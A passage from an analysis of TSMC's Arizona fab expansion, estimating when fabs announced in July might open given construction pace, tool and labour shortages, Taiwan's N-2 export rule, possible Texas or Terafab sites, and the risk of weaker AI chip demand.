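The second fab slipped further, for a different reason. In January 2024 Mark Liu, then chairman, told analysts that it would open in 2027 or 2028 instead of 2026. The shell was under construction, but TSMC had not decided which process to use there, and Liu said the choice depended partly on how much support the US government would provide. By April 2024, when TSMC signed preliminary terms for its federal grant, the target was 2028.

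TSMC then brought the date forward because of AI demand. Focus Taiwan reported that by April 2026 the company was aiming for the second half of 2027, and in October the company narrowed this to the third quarter. If TSMC meets that target, the fab will open about a year later than first planned.

TSMC also aims to get through the stage that held up the first fab much faster at the second. The first fab received its first tools in December 2022, almost two years before volume production. Tools began to arrive at the second fab in the fourth quarter of 2026, so its third-quarter target, which it has not yet met, allows at most a year for the same stage. TSMC now has crews in Phoenix who have done the work before, and it has run the 3nm process in Taiwan since 2022.

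The table's estimate for the third fab is based on these two installation times. Its tools are due from September 2027. It would start volume production by September 2028 at the second fab's pace, or in the autumn of 2029 at the first fab's pace. The slower pace is quite possible, because this will be the first Arizona fab to make nanosheet transistors.

### An estimate for the July fabs

If the first of the July fabs takes as long as the first two Arizona fabs, 4.5 to 4.7 years from announcement, it will start volume production in the first half of 2031. This is an inference from two fabs, one of which has not yet started volume production, and TSMC has given no such date.

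The two intervals are also hard to compare because TSMC announced the fabs at different stages. When it announced the first fab in May 2020, it did not yet own a site in Phoenix. It bought the land that December and started building in 2021, so construction and tool installation took about three and a half years. TSMC had already started building the second fab when it announced it, so construction and tool installation there will have taken at least 4.7 years.

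TSMC could build the July fabs faster because it already has the land, nearby suppliers and an agreement with the building unions. It had neither the suppliers nor the agreement in 2020. When investors pressed Wei for details of the American expansion in January 2026, he pointed only to the second land purchase as a signal of more fabs, according to Tuan and Gorin in *TSMC Sees Strong 2026 on AI Demand, Plans More Overseas Spending*, so TSMC was already planning for more fabs by then.

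A new fab in Tainan shows how quickly TSMC can work under better conditions. 张 reports that the company said in October it had decided to build another 3nm fab there and would begin volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. That is less than the two to three years Wei allows for building a fab, so TSMC had probably already done some of the preparation. TSMC is unlikely to match this pace in Phoenix soon, but its fabs there need not all take three times as long.

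The main reason to expect a later date is that TSMC has yet to open the second to sixth wafer fabs on the site, and the earliest in the July plan would be the seventh. If the third opens in September 2028, TSMC would then have to open one every seven or eight months for the seventh to open in the spring of 2031. The gap between the first and second will be nearly three years. At a slower pace of one a year after the third, the seventh would open in 2032 or 2033.

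TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab in December 2026. If that fab takes as long to open after groundbreaking as the first two did, it will open between mid-2030 and late 2031. A wafer fab from the July plan could open as early as the first half of 2031 only if TSMC built it at almost the same time as the fifth. The first wafer fab from the plan will therefore probably open after the first half of 2031.

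Packaging fabs could start production sooner than wafer fabs. Amkor plans to take less than two and a half years from groundbreaking to production at its plant in Peoria. TSMC has two other packaging fabs to build first in Phoenix, but packaging capacity is scarce enough that it might build one of the packaging fabs in the July plan before the wafer fabs.

The budget gives a rough idea of when TSMC could finish the whole plan. Focus Taiwan reported $44 billion of approved investment. If TSMC had already spent all of that in Arizona, it would have about $221 billion left to spend. If it spent a third of a steady $75 billion annual budget there, it would need about nine years, until 2035. If the budget grew by 10% a year from 2027, it would finish spending in 2033. Either way, the last fab would probably open well after the first.

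### Do the October plans leave room for them?

In October, Wei spoke of nearly 20 fabs, 13 in Taiwan and five or six overseas. Any estimate of whether the July fabs will start soon depends partly on what he was counting. The summary above 张's transcript gives the total as nearly 25 projects, but the lower number matches what TSMC had said a month earlier.

On 2 September Cliff Hou, a senior vice president at TSMC, told an industry forum in Taiwan that the company was building nearly 20 fabs at once, compared with four or five in the past. *台积电历史性扩张* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency Cailianshe, gives the same split as Wei, with 13 in Taiwan and five or six overseas, and describes all of them as already under construction. Wei's October figures are therefore most likely a count of current projects, even though he spoke of the next several years.

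Current projects account for all five or six of the overseas fabs, so none of them is from the July plan. In September 2026 TSMC was working on the third and fourth wafer fabs in Arizona and on the first packaging fab there. It also had two fabs under way elsewhere, its second in Kumamoto, Japan, and one in Dresden, Germany. Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* records that both were under construction in October 2025. TSMC's *Company Profile* dates the start of work in Dresden to 2024 and says that fab is for much older processes, from 28nm to 12nm. The total is five, or six if it includes Arizona's second fab, whose building was complete but still needed its tools.

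The result is nearly the same if Wei instead meant fabs TSMC has yet to begin. TSMC still has to build the fifth and sixth wafer fabs and the second packaging fab from the March 2025 plan. If it started nothing new in Japan or Germany, those three would leave two or three places for the four or more fabs in the July plan.

In October 2026 TSMC had probably not started building any of the fabs in its July plan. Wei's remark that TSMC has a plan suggests that it has set tentative dates, but it can still change them at little cost.

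### Texas and Terafab

TSMC is also looking for places to build outside Arizona. In September, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Texas Expansion That Could Top US$265B* (2026) relayed a report from Taiwan's Economic Daily News, which cited unnamed sources. Wei confirmed part of the report on the October call. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*, he said TSMC was looking beyond Arizona to see "whether we can get another chance to expand our capacity". TSMC had sent teams to assess Texas, one of the options.

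Wei did not confirm the sum, and there is good reason to doubt TSMC could spend that much soon. A Texas project as large as the Arizona one would bring the cost of the two to $530 billion, about seven years of TSMC's worldwide capital spending at $75 billion a year. A smaller project seems more likely, at least at first.

The talks about Terafab, Musk's planned factory complex, are about using capacity there. Wei said that TSMC must run any plant it takes part in, ABC News reported. Musk had written on X earlier that month that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC would at most sublease part of it. One of them will have to change his position before there is a deal. Leasing a finished clean room could save TSMC several years of construction, but Terafab has to be built first.

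A site in Texas could speed up or delay Arizona's fabs. TSMC would gain another pool of construction workers and another power grid, so it could add American capacity without waiting for workers and power to become available in Phoenix. But the two sites would compete for machines, money and experienced engineers. TSMC could also build some of Arizona's planned capacity in Texas instead, in which case the later fabs in the July plan might be delayed even if its total American output grew on schedule.

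### Machines and experienced people

Hou said in September that TSMC's July forecast of its quarterly tool purchases was about 1.9 times its forecast from the previous December. He had never seen such growth in 30 years. He named a shortage of construction workers as the biggest constraint, followed by the pressure on equipment suppliers to deliver, and said the supply chain would struggle to keep up in the short term. Huang was more optimistic in July, when he told investors that he foresaw no bottlenecks. Hou was speaking to suppliers and had reason to press them, but the growth he described explains why Huang acknowledged tight supply in October.

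The shortage should matter less for the fabs in the July plan. A fab that opens in 2031 needs its tools in about 2030, which gives equipment makers time to expand. Charlie Chan noted on the July call that ASML had just announced more capacity for extreme-ultraviolet machines for 2028, and asked whether competitors might take those delivery slots. Late tools are more likely to delay the fabs due in 2027 and 2028. Because the same crews move from one building to the next, a delay to those fabs could also push back later ones.

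TSMC may find it harder to add experienced managers than machines. Y.J. Mii, one of its chief operating officers, said in September that the overseas expansion faced a talent management gap (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's overseas expansion faces talent management gap, says co-COO Y.J. Mii*). In 2023 TSMC solved the installation problem in Phoenix by sending people from Taiwan, but it now has fewer people to spare because it has 13 fabs to build at home.

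### A14 and Taiwan's limit on overseas technology

If the new wafer fabs open in the early 2030s, N2 will be more than five years old. TSMC could still use N2 in them, since it plans to open 3nm fabs in 2028, when 3nm will be about as old. But A14 is likely to be a strong candidate. Wei said in October that more customers were taking part in A14's development than had for N2 at the same stage, and that he expected A14 to become the larger node.

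TSMC has taken more than four years to bring a process from Taiwan to volume production in Arizona. N2 would take two and a half to four years, based on the dates estimated above. A14 is due in Taiwan in 2028, so at N2's pace it would reach Arizona between 2030 and 2032, probably in the fifth fab first. A fab from the July plan could then use a process that engineers at the site already knew.

Taiwan's government may influence when the new fabs could start production. In late 2025 Taiwanese officials described an "N-2" rule, where N is TSMC's newest process generation in Taiwan and the company may use abroad only processes at least two generations behind it. The rule's effect depends on what counts as a generation. The count could include A16 and the later versions of A14 separately, or it could include only full nodes, which have arrived about three years apart (N3, N2, A14 and two successors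 that TSMC has not announced).

| What counts as a generation | 3nm allowed abroad | N2 allowed abroad | A14 allowed abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16, A13 and A12 count too | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 at the earliest |
| Only full nodes | 2028 | About 2031 | About 2034 |

These dates are inferences from TSMC's roadmap. TSMC's plan to make 3nm chips in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 fits the first row much better. The company would hardly have brought that date forward, or asked the economics ministry to approve another $20 billion for the site, if it expected the government to forbid the process there. So the officials either count A16 as a generation or apply the rule flexibly.

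The rule is therefore unlikely to delay the July fabs, because even under the strict count, TSMC could produce N2 abroad by about 2031. The rule could still prevent the fabs from opening with A14, and a future government could interpret it more strictly if the public grew more worried about losing the industry.

Fabs that open later may also need different machines. Wei said in October that in 2030 TSMC would adopt High-NA EUV lithography machines, which print finer patterns. He expected them to be mature and cheap enough for volume production by then. They are larger than current machines, so if TSMC wants the option of using them in the fabs announced in July, it has to design the buildings to fit them, perhaps before it has used any in volume production in Taiwan.

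### If demand for AI chips falls

Wei said in October 2026 that demand was still "far above our capability today to supply". The fabs announced in July will not ease that shortage, which TSMC hopes to narrow in 2027 with fabs it is already building. It is building about four times as many fabs at once as it used to. If the fabs under construction catch up with demand by the end of the decade, the case for the July fabs will depend on demand growing after that, and Wei's forecast of very strong demand extends only to 2029 or 2030.

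AI shares fell in mid-October because investors were worried about the debts of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing. TSMC's shares dropped 2% on the day it reported record profits, while Samsung and SK hynix lost more than 8%, according to *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff* (Deutscher, 2026). Intel was down 6.6% at one point that day. Chip stocks recovered some of their losses after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling.

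TSMC pays for its fabs mainly out of its own earnings, so falling share prices do not stop it from building. The danger is that companies such as CoreWeave, which borrow to buy AI processors from TSMC's customers, will order fewer if lenders charge them more or turn them away. The drop would reach TSMC after a delay, because chip designers would first work through their existing orders and inventory. TSMC had not visibly slowed down by December, when it broke ground on the fifth fab, but it would probably have started a single fab anyway.

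TSMC usually protects itself against a downturn by finishing a building and waiting to install the tools, as it did with the second Arizona fab. This works less well in Phoenix than in Taiwan, because the building makes up more of a fab's cost. If construction is 10% to 20% of the cost in Taiwan and five times as expensive in Arizona, it is 36% to 56% of the cost in Arizona. An empty building there would tie up that share of the money, so TSMC has a stronger reason to delay the foundations too. However, the tariff quotas in the January trade deal give TSMC a reason to start building, because they reward capacity under construction.

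The timing of a downturn would matter as much as its depth. For a fab due to open in 2031, TSMC would probably order most of the tools in 2028 or 2029. If AI spending fell before then, TSMC could postpone the fab and lose little beyond the cost of site work. If spending fell in 2030, the company would have a nearly finished fab full of machines, which it would probably open on time and run below capacity.
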